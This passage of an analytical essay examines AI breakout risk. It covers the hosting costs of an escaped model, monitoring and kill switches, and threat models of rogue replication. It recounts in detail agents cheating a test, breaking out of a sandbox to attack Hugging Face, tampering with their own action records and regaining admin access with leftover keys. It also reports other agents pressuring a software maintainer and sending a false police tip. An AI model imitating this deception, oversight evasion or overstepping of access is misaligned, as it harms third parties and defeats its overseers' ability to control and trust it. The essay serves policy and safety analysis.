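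Rental prices vary widely by supplier and contract length. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server costs 8 × 24 × $3 = $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. Electricity accounts for only about $25 a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the rent is mainly for the use of scarce hardware.

The result depends heavily on the size of the model and the number of bytes used to store each weight. Using fewer bytes saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

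| Model | Weights file | H200 chips | Power | Rent per day | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, two bytes each | 2,000 GB | 16 | 20 kW | $1,152 | $420,000 |
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 8 | 10 kW | $576 | $210,000 |
| A trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 4 | 5 kW | $288 | $105,000 |
| 27 billion weights, one byte each | 27 GB | 1 | 1.3 kW | $72 | $26,000 |

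An agent would have to complete about three $200 jobs a day to cover daily costs of $576. If clients accepted only 40% of its work, it would have to attempt about seven. A small business could manage these sums, but they leave out the cost of finding customers, handling complaints and replacing accounts that a platform closes.

Renting a whole server is also an expensive way to run one agent. The highly active agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe uses about $75 of tokens a day, bought from a provider that shares each server among many customers. Our hypothetical escaped model would pay nearly eight times as much for its own server, so it would need to keep at least eight such agents busy and earning to match the provider's price per agent. Buying tokens would be cheaper, but the provider could close the account.

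### Finding the chips and the money

An AI could rent chips or steal the use of them. Renting usually requires passing an identity check. The first RepliBench results, in 2025, showed that models struggled with these checks but could already start up rented machines. An AI would not have to pass the check itself if a person were willing to sign the contract.

Stolen compute is free but may not last, because the owner can notice the theft. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) quotes a report by an Alibaba-affiliated team whose agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team also found traffic consistent with cryptomining, which means using computers to earn cryptocurrency. No prompt included instructions for either. The activity set off security alerts, which the team first treated as an ordinary breach. This second-hand account suggests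 that an agent can use its makers' chips to earn money without being told to, but it doesn't indicate that the agent spent any money on its own upkeep.

Of these requirements, steady income has the least evidence behind it. An escaped model that sold ordinary work would compete with honest firms running the same open-weight model on the same chips. Those firms could undercut it because they can sign long contracts, get discounts and advertise under their own names. Fraud wouldn't face that competition, but it attracts attention from police and banks. Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-supporting agent in April 2026, though a successful one might avoid publicity.

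### Surviving attempts to shut it down

An agent on its developer's servers is the easiest to stop, if someone notices it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

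Detecting attacks is harder than it appears from the procedure. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. Developers can also cut off what an agent needs without finding every process it has started. For example, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a "kill switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. This works while the agent relies on credentials the operator can revoke, but it does little about a copy that has its own accounts elsewhere.

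METR's 2024 threat model of "rogue replication" covers what could happen after that point. Copies of a model would earn money, buy more compute, make more copies and hide from the authorities. The population could start from stolen or published weights, so no AI would have to escape by itself. METR saw no decisive barrier to such a population becoming very large, and thought the authorities might struggle to find copies spread over many hidden clusters. METR was assessing the obstacles at a time when models could do few of the steps reliably.

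Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful about finding such agents, because the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers. An agent that relies on these models must send them a request for every step of its reasoning. The researchers call this the "inference chokepoint" and consider it the most reliable place to look. But they rate monitoring it as only moderately feasible, and they consider copies spread across other infrastructure difficult to detect unless regulators can demand private data. The chokepoint would also matter less if open-weight models were good enough for the agent's purposes, because the agent could run one on its own rented server.

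In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence. This lock would work wherever the copy ran. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Every country with access to the most advanced chips would have to require the lock, and chips already in use would presumably keep running without it.

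Defenders can use AI as well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects the future internet to resemble an ecology of attacking and defending agents, where some AI systems find niches and live off the infrastructure. Like weeds on a farm, these systems could survive without controlling the infrastructure, and defenders might seldom remove them all.

### Repairs, power stations and chip factories

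Even a copy that nobody can find depends on people to keep its data centre running. Chips fail quite often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it reported that faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a server with eight chips would have a fault about once every two years. The program would need a technician to deal with each fault, though the work takes only an afternoon.

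A competent small firm could run a copy of a trillion-weight model, but no country today can maintain on its own the whole supply chain needed to make replacement hardware. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes, using parts from a large network of suppliers. Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and need very pure chemicals, stable power and thousands of skilled staff. The power grid needs its own crews and spare transformers.

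Mueller accuses people who fear superintelligence of assuming that superior calculation will give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. A system may work out how to run a power station without having one to run. People own the mines, factories and machines and built them for their own purposes, so an AI would have to gain control of them by some means other than thinking. His argument is strongest against stories in which a machine becomes brilliant and takes command of the world's industry within days.

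The usual reply is that an AI could get people to do physical work for it. Many people already do physical jobs for employers they have met only online, and an AI with money could hire some of them. It could also persuade or deceive others into helping. This is a good answer to the claim that a program without hands can do nothing physical, but it is less convincing as an account of how an AI could keep a whole economy running. Maintaining a chip factory takes thousands of people over many years, and they would have to go on cooperating after their governments told them to stop.

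Robots might eventually replace those workers, but they would need factories, spare parts and power. Until robots could supply all of these, the AI would still depend on people. Mueller's objection therefore holds as long as there is some necessary job that only people can do. How long that will be is an open question, and people are building robots and automating factories for ordinary commercial reasons.

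The most troublesome reply to Mueller's argument is that an escaped AI would not need to make its own chips in its first year, or even its tenth, because people would go on making them for everyone. It could rent them like any other customer and wait. Physical dependence is therefore a weak obstacle to an AI that hides, earns money and grows. It is a much stronger obstacle to a sudden extermination of humanity, because an AI that wrecked the economy before it could replace the workers would also destroy its own supply of chips and power.

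### Responding through the infrastructure

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five "survival dependencies" for an AI: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. An AI operating worldwide would need all five, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. People can try to contain the AI by cutting off its access to them. They must then remove the AI before restoring service, because dormant copies on scattered devices could start up again.

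Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from resistance by an adversary. In an accident, trading agents might interact faster than anyone can supervise and drain a market of money. Automatic circuit breakers suit this case because disconnecting the agents stops the problem, and operators can then reset the system quickly. An AI that intentionally undermines human control would adapt, so the response has to escalate. It might start with isolating particular machines, then shutting down networks and denying compute, and end with turning off power and production.

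The last of these measures would hurt everyone else, since hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries need power. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic collateral damage only to prevent something worse, and wants governments to prepare by securing food, medicines and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can get through it, and an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to expect one.

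*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines three measures the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI spread across the world. The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. The strongest pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna.

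A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field from an electromagnetic pulse tenfold. Large data centres may have similar protection, so the pulses might spare them and wreck the power grid. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take some 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

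Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. Operators could interfere with the systems that route traffic or look up addresses, or physically disconnect cables and equipment. This would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but the internet has many redundant routes and no single owner, so a complete shutdown is unlikely. It would also disconnect businesses and emergency services. The third option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue one for resources or hunt it down. They might cause less collateral damage, but they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and planning before a crisis more important.

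This conclusion applies to a much more capable system than the one paying $576 a day for a server. Vermeer assumes an AI that is global, threatens humanity and can function without human maintainers, and leaves aside local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those measures would work well against a few rented servers once somebody had found them. The collateral damage from stopping the AI rises steeply as it spreads, so finding it early is very important.

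### Putting the premises together

The breakout argument needs all five of its premises, about the AI's growth, aims, exit, upkeep and defence, to be true. If the premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These percentages are illustrations, but they show why a story can sound plausible at each step and still be improbable as a whole.

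In tests, Clark reports success rates of about 80%, 53% and 88% on three successive stages of an AI attack, the last with the help of some ready-made tools. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of about 37%, even though each stage worked more than half the time.

A low chance for one attempt may not stay low over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

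1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 3.1%, the chance of at least one success is 50% after 22 attempts and about 96% after 100. Companies run millions of agents, so these figures would be alarming if the attempts were independent, as the formula assumes. But some of the premises describe conditions that all the attempts share. If AI never grows far beyond human ability, for example, every attempt will fail for that reason.

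Suppose instead that growth and defence each have a 50% chance of favouring the AI, with the same outcome for every system, while aims, exit and upkeep vary from one system to the next. A single attempt still has a 3.1% chance of success. Ten attempts raise this to about 18%, compared with 27% if all five factors varied. More attempts can never raise it above 25%, the chance that growth and defence both favour the AI.

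The premises are also linked, since growth would make the later steps easier. Suppose growth has a 50% chance, and each of the other four premises has an 80% chance if growth is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each premise then has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all five are true is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%, more than six times what it would be if the premises were independent. Multiplying five separate guesses can therefore badly understate the risk. Growth would also work against the AI in some ways, because a larger model costs more to host and is harder to hide, and defenders would have better AI too.

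Failed attempts can lower the risk if people notice them and fix what went wrong. If growth and defence are taken as settled in the AI's favour, a first attempt has a 12.5% chance of success. If each failure then leads people to fix enough weaknesses to halve the chance of the next attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds levels off at about 23%, even with endless attempts. If the chance stayed at 12.5%, six attempts would be enough to make a success more likely than not.

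## What the incidents of 2026 show

Failed attempts make later ones harder only if people understand what they have caught. In the two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw parts of what the agents were doing and closed some of the gaps, but the agents then found others. The break-in is the best documented incident of the year because of two long reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. Two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote.

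### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of text hidden in the target program. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it ran the agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

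ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw named in the instructions, so those tasks have no solution. Some agents still had budgets large enough to run for days. An agent given an unsolvable task could not pass honestly, and its training favoured carrying on, so it looked for other ways to pass.

Agents had started leaving notes for one another in May, during training. One couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a request for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the same server, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the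 server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

A new message board appeared the next day. According to OpenAI, agents trained while the first board was in use found a new way to make one. Deleting the old messages had not removed the behaviour, presumably because training had already built it into the weights.

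OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board, and by the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Few agents that knew about the attack stayed out of it. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

### What the agents were after

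Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, which they believed would check their transcripts. Early accounts had said that they broke in to steal the answers. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that the scorer would fail any agent that had not used the prescribed flaw. They then spent most of their effort on making a false pass look genuine. OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

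The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, in Cybernetic Forests, quotes one agent as writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a person to the misbehaviour. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that none did.

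Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. The agents that organised this work mostly recruited ones with little budget left, but they also pressed one with a very large budget to end its run early. It worried about the trade-off, then gave in with the words "Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own pass would have no reason to do this, so the episode is some evidence that copies of a model can act on a shared goal. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

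Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident would read the same records.

The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

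### Who noticed and how it ended

The attack peaked on 11 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

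At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The attack may therefore have lost its main coordinators without anybody at OpenAI meaning to stop it.

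Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It also got the cloud company Modal to cut off their access to a customer's rented machine, which they had been using as a base. When an access token stopped working, one agent considered making a new one but decided to wait. Another guessed that a server was overloaded and also waited. An AI determined to stay free would presumably have tried harder to regain access.

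Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI looked at its agents after an alert about other activity. It linked them to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that the company had been unaware of their involvement for about a week.

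In this case, the supplier had the power to stop the system but did not know that it should. Hugging Face had no power over the models, yet it did more to end the attack, by changing the access controls on its own systems. People who hold the embedded view can fairly cite this as evidence that there are many places to intervene, although the supplier, which was best placed to do so, was the last to find out.

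### What left and what stayed

The agents acted on other companies' systems. Stolen credentials and private files also moved between companies' systems, and the agents ran small programs of their own on Hugging Face's machines. Those programs carried out instructions from the agents, whose model was still running at OpenAI.

According to the public account, the weights stayed where they were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) states clearly that the agents did not exfiltrate themselves, and that as a last resort someone could have gone to the machines and unplugged them. The break-in was therefore a sandbox exit, which is low on the ladder of escape, and it did not test the upkeep premise.

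Hugging Face had to rebuild trust in its own machines because of what the agents did there, and it would have been about as badly off wherever the weights were. This is a reason not to measure danger by whether a model has escaped its infrastructure. Both sides sometimes do this, one by watching for an escape and the other by pointing out that none has happened.

### The six days after the attack

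Much less is public about the days between 13 and 19 July. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to stop at 13 July, so they did not examine what the agents did to OpenAI itself.

OpenAI says that on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked machines that supported its sandboxes. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. They found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain access that OpenAI thought it had closed. They also obtained credentials for other internal services. In response, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

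In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls the takeover of part of OpenAI's systems even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. He says the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or even having copied out their weights. He doubts that they did, "because we'd see the fires from space by now" (quoted in Platformer). The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* also considers a copy unlikely, but demands that OpenAI demonstrate that none is running elsewhere, arguing that "I'm pretty sure it's OK" should not be good enough.

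Patel's is not the best reason for doubt, because a copy that quietly rented a server would be hard to see, unlike one that made trouble. A better reason is that controlling the machines that run sandboxes is not the same as having access to the weights, just as the Codex program on a user's laptop never handles the weights at OpenAI. Another is that the agents seem to have still been working on the test. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents changed evaluation settings that day and retrieved private grading code.

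However, the agents controlled machines that held some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues say that by the time OpenAI saved the contents of the message board on 20 July, agents with that level of access could fairly easily have edited or deleted messages. The absence of a trace is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the records had been out of reach. OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its own models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running.

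So a copy of the weights is unlikely to exist outside OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check this. An independent review of those six days, like the one METR and Redwood carried out for the week before, would do much to settle the question.

### Takeover from inside

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal essay quoted by Platformer that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, passed unfinished work on to successors and researched how to falsify their records. Cotra expects that another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. Newer and more capable models might then join it and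 weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed them more and more of its work. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within about six months, or by early 2027.

The 50% figure is an impression, and nobody knows how to measure the remaining distance. The main thing the agents lacked was a reason to stay hidden. They were preoccupied with a scorer, made little effort to hide from people, and stopped pursuing routes that did not help with the test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

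In Cotra's route to takeover, the agents would gain control of the company without escaping from it. They would keep running on the company's chips, and the company would keep paying for them. This combines the embedded view of where an AI is with the separate-agent view of what it might do. If she is right, an AI's dependence on its developer would protect people only until the developer came to depend on the AI.

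Jack Clark was struck by the agents' cooperation, and worries that AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people do. The transcripts partly support this. The agents divided up the work, assigned tasks and devised a way to sign messages so that none could pose as another. But they also interfered with each other, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a plan before going ahead. In the period that METR examined, they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

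Scott Alexander reached a verdict similar to Cotra's before her report came out. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had removed some of the guardrails, but still calls the incident a misaligned AI going rogue. Alexander considers the objection that the AI was only doing what it was told, and replies that misalignment was always going to work this way, as in the paperclip story, where the machine also does what it was told.

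Alexander wrote when people still thought that the agents wanted the answers. In fact, they already had the answers and broke into a company to make their cheating look legitimate. That is at least as far from what OpenAI wanted, so his argument still holds. The paperclip comparison fits less well in another respect, because making paperclips has no end point, unlike a test. However, some agents set up programs to send the board information about the scorer after their own runs had ended, so their concern for the project outlasted their part in it. No one has shown that this concern extended beyond the test.

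The incident modestly supports the aims premise. It shows that a goal can last for days and pass from one agent to another, which is more than earlier evidence had shown, but the goal still came from a test.

### Bad engineering or a normal accident

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, thinks all of this misses the point. In an interview that the institute summarises, she says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the break-in. She says talk of autonomy and intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models sound unstoppable.

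Much of the record supports her view. OpenAI connected a hacking test to a server that could reach the internet, let agents share one credential, and resumed the tests two days after finding that the agents had taken over the server. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI added only afterwards, should be standard. The security specialist Joshua Saxe said that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar likewise calls the incident more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, and would prefer a dry account like those written after air crashes.

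Khlaaf's explanation is incomplete, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them attacked a company unrelated to their task after noting that they shouldn't. A spreadsheet on the same badly protected server would not have left it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI trained the model and built the sandbox, so admitting both failures is not an obvious way to avoid responsibility.

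The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also focuses on the system around the agents but is more forgiving. It borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in very complex systems, however good the management, because parts interact in ways nobody can foresee.

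The foundation cites Robert Morris's program of 1988 as a precedent. It reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, and a handful of administrators stopped it mostly because they happened to know one another's phone numbers. The first Computer Emergency Response Team, with four part-time staff, was announced five weeks later. Building an international network of such teams took most of two decades. The foundation argues that minor accidents like these are valuable if people learn from them, and it would rather build up the ability to respond than ban certain kinds of experiments.

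Khlaaf says that basic precautions would have prevented the break-in, while the foundation draws on Perrow's theory of accidents that good management can't prevent, so they can't both be entirely right. The evidence favours Khlaaf on this point, because management was flawed. Staff saw a message board on 27 June and let the run continue. Perrow's theory does help explain why the warnings were hard to read. Impossible tasks, a shared server and training in persistence were each fairly harmless, and the trouble came from combining them. Perrow also thought that society might have to redesign or abandon technologies that produce such accidents, a conclusion the foundation openly sets aside.

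The comparison with Morris's program is also limited because accidents are harder to learn from when their cause adapts. Morris's program could not adopt new methods once administrators had understood it. OpenAI closed its agents' first route on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had a second by 8 July.

### The word "rogue"

Salvaggio objects to calling the models "rogue", because OpenAI took away the safeguards, set impossible tasks that the models couldn't quit, and left them a way to escape. He notes that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 make up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. He also thinks "1,200 agents" wrongly suggests 1,200 independent minds, when nearly all of them were runs of the same model. He calls this a "stochastic flock", after the description of language models as parrots that repeat patterns in their training data.

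Salvaggio is right about the counting. If 90% of 533 copies join a crime, that is closer to one disposition showing up hundreds of times than to 533 people each making a separate decision. This makes the agents' agreement less remarkable, but it also means that a single fault in training can produce hundreds of attackers at once. His further claim, that extra copies mostly duplicate one another, fits the transcripts less well. Copies with different tasks and histories took on different jobs, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have.

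Two experts in the Scientific American article disagree about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, says they did not go rogue, because they did what they were asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, would reserve the word for behaviour that goes far beyond what the developer intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals. Hobbhahn's view is stronger, because the agents were told to use only the named flaw and did not follow that instruction. They also showed no malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write his company's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

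Alexander cites a stricter definition from Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. No known incident in 2026 meets Hammond's definition, but several meet Hobbhahn's. Much of the disagreement in July between people who were alarmed and people who were not came from their using different definitions.

A last group suspects exaggeration. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors hear as a story about how powerful they are. OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate because it was preparing to sell shares. But Hugging Face reported the attack first, and to the FBI, before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, and the later disclosures made OpenAI look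 careless as well as powerful. Suspicion of hype is fair for headlines from the first week, but it does not explain away the 1,300 transcripts that outside researchers have examined.

### Other incidents

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, during a cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model already had an internet connection and did not have to break out of anything, so the case provides little evidence about the exit premise.

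The AISI incident reveals more about aims, because the institute later replayed the scenario with variations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. This weakens the excuse that the model thought it was playing a game, though a model may not believe what it is told in a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour has improved. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

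Anthropic's October report on unintended actions covered real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other outlets reported that the site's operators marked the tip as spam and that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Sending a false tip takes little intelligence, so the incident has little to do with AI becoming more capable. The delay is more troubling for anyone who relies on people to step in and stop an AI.

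Ruiz's newsletter of 28 September, *Did OpenAI lose control?*, reports that OpenAI paused training again after agents left a sandbox and probed government sites. If this is accurate, the repairs after July did not stop agents from leaving sandboxes.

According to an account that circulated in March, an agent mined cryptocurrency on its makers' chips. This is the only one of these cases that involves money, and so the only one relevant to the upkeep premise.

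| Incident | Effect on the breakout argument | Effect on the embedded view |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Supports exit, but only from a sandbox. Gives modest support to aims. Leaves growth and upkeep untouched. Counts somewhat against the defence premise, since Hugging Face shut the agents out | Supports the claim that AI runs at its owner's expense and on its owner's machines. Weakens the claim that risks arise at deployment |
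| Control of OpenAI's research cluster | Supports exit from a sandbox. Leaves open whether weights left | Weakens the idea that a system cannot act against the people it depends on |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Gives some support to aims. Leaves exit and upkeep untouched | Supports the emphasis on the people who grant access and remove safeguards |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Supports agents' readiness to get round restrictions. Leaves growth and upkeep untouched | Supports the claim that people can cut off access. Weakens confidence that they will notice in time |
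| Cryptocurrency mining | Hints at one part of upkeep, earning money. Leaves the rest untouched | Supports the claim that owners can catch misuse of their own machines |

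## What each view implies for risk and policy

After the break-in at Hugging Face, people who see AI as a separate agent want to know why OpenAI's model was willing to attack an unrelated company, while those who see it as part of its infrastructure want to know why OpenAI ran a hacking test on a server with a route to the internet. Both questions deserve answers, but they lead to different research budgets and laws.

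### If the main danger is escape

On the separate-agent view, the worst outcome is permanently losing control of an AI system. People can repair most of the harm a system does as long as they can still correct the system, but they can't correct one that has copied itself to machines nobody can find. A fine or a lawsuit would then come too late, so safeguards have to work in advance.

The proposed remedies for a breakout correspond to the premises of the breakout argument. Alignment researchers try to give systems acceptable aims and to detect hidden ones. Limits on training would slow the growth of capability. Secure weights and better sandboxes make it harder for a system to escape, identity checks on people who rent chips make it harder for it to keep running, and reliable shutdown methods help the defenders. Since the argument fails if any premise is false, one remedy that always worked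 would be enough. None is that reliable, so people who fear a breakout usually want several.

Limits on training usually work through chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so a government can count them and find the buildings that house them, which it can't do with ideas.

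This advantage may not last. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes training methods that need less communication between machines. These methods let a developer spread one run over several sites, or let volunteers contribute their own computers. If a law applied to any site with more than 10,000 chips, for example, a developer could avoid it by using five sites with 8,000 each. Kryś and colleagues warn that such methods would also make training harder to detect and shut down.

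Most of these remedies do little against an obedient system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that following instructions correctly can't prevent harm when the instructions are harmful. If a user wants to poison someone, a model that perfectly shares the user's aims is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

### If the main danger is what people do with AI

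On the embedded view, an AI system acts through access that people give it, so the main dangers are misuse, accidents, concentrated power and firms that avoid responsibility. Governments can respond with mostly familiar remedies: write rules for particular uses, such as lending or medicine, make companies pay for the damage they cause, and stop a few firms from controlling the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor add resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures whatever their cause. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better protected against hackers, rogue agents and burst pipes. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also advise governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. For instance, if only three licensed firms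 could train advanced models, a flaw in one firm's model would affect a third of the market.

A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that this argument against regulation does not apply to laws that address present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

People who worry about loss of control have also come to favour resilience. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the second Singapore Consensus on safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It adds societal resilience to the first edition's topics of risk assessment, development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also lists AI that undermines human control among its urgent research problems, so its contributors apparently saw no need to choose between the two views.

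Resilience works only if society survives the first failure and can learn from it, so it will not reassure someone who expects a single breakout to be permanent.

### Systems too useful to switch off

An AI system can also become hard to stop because people rely on it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a computer is often an effective safeguard. But an organisation may have the legal right and physical access to switch a system off, yet have no workable way to do without it.

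A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the decision. Suppose an operator receives a warning about an AI system. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *L* the loss if it is right and the operator does nothing, and *S* the cost of switching off. Switching off is worthwhile if

p > S/L

Let *L* be $100 million. If trained staff can take over at a cost of $1 million, the operator should act once the chance of that loss is just over 1%. If those staff left years ago and a shutdown would cost $60 million, the operator should wait until the chance is above 60%. An equally dangerous AI system can then do much more before a sensible person would stop it. Early warnings rarely justify that much confidence. OpenAI's staff saw their agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, and let the run continue.

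The remedy is to keep *S* low by retaining people who can do the work and practising the handover. A fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces, so spare copies of the AI system are a poor substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy can keep a service running during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to stop.

### Lock-in

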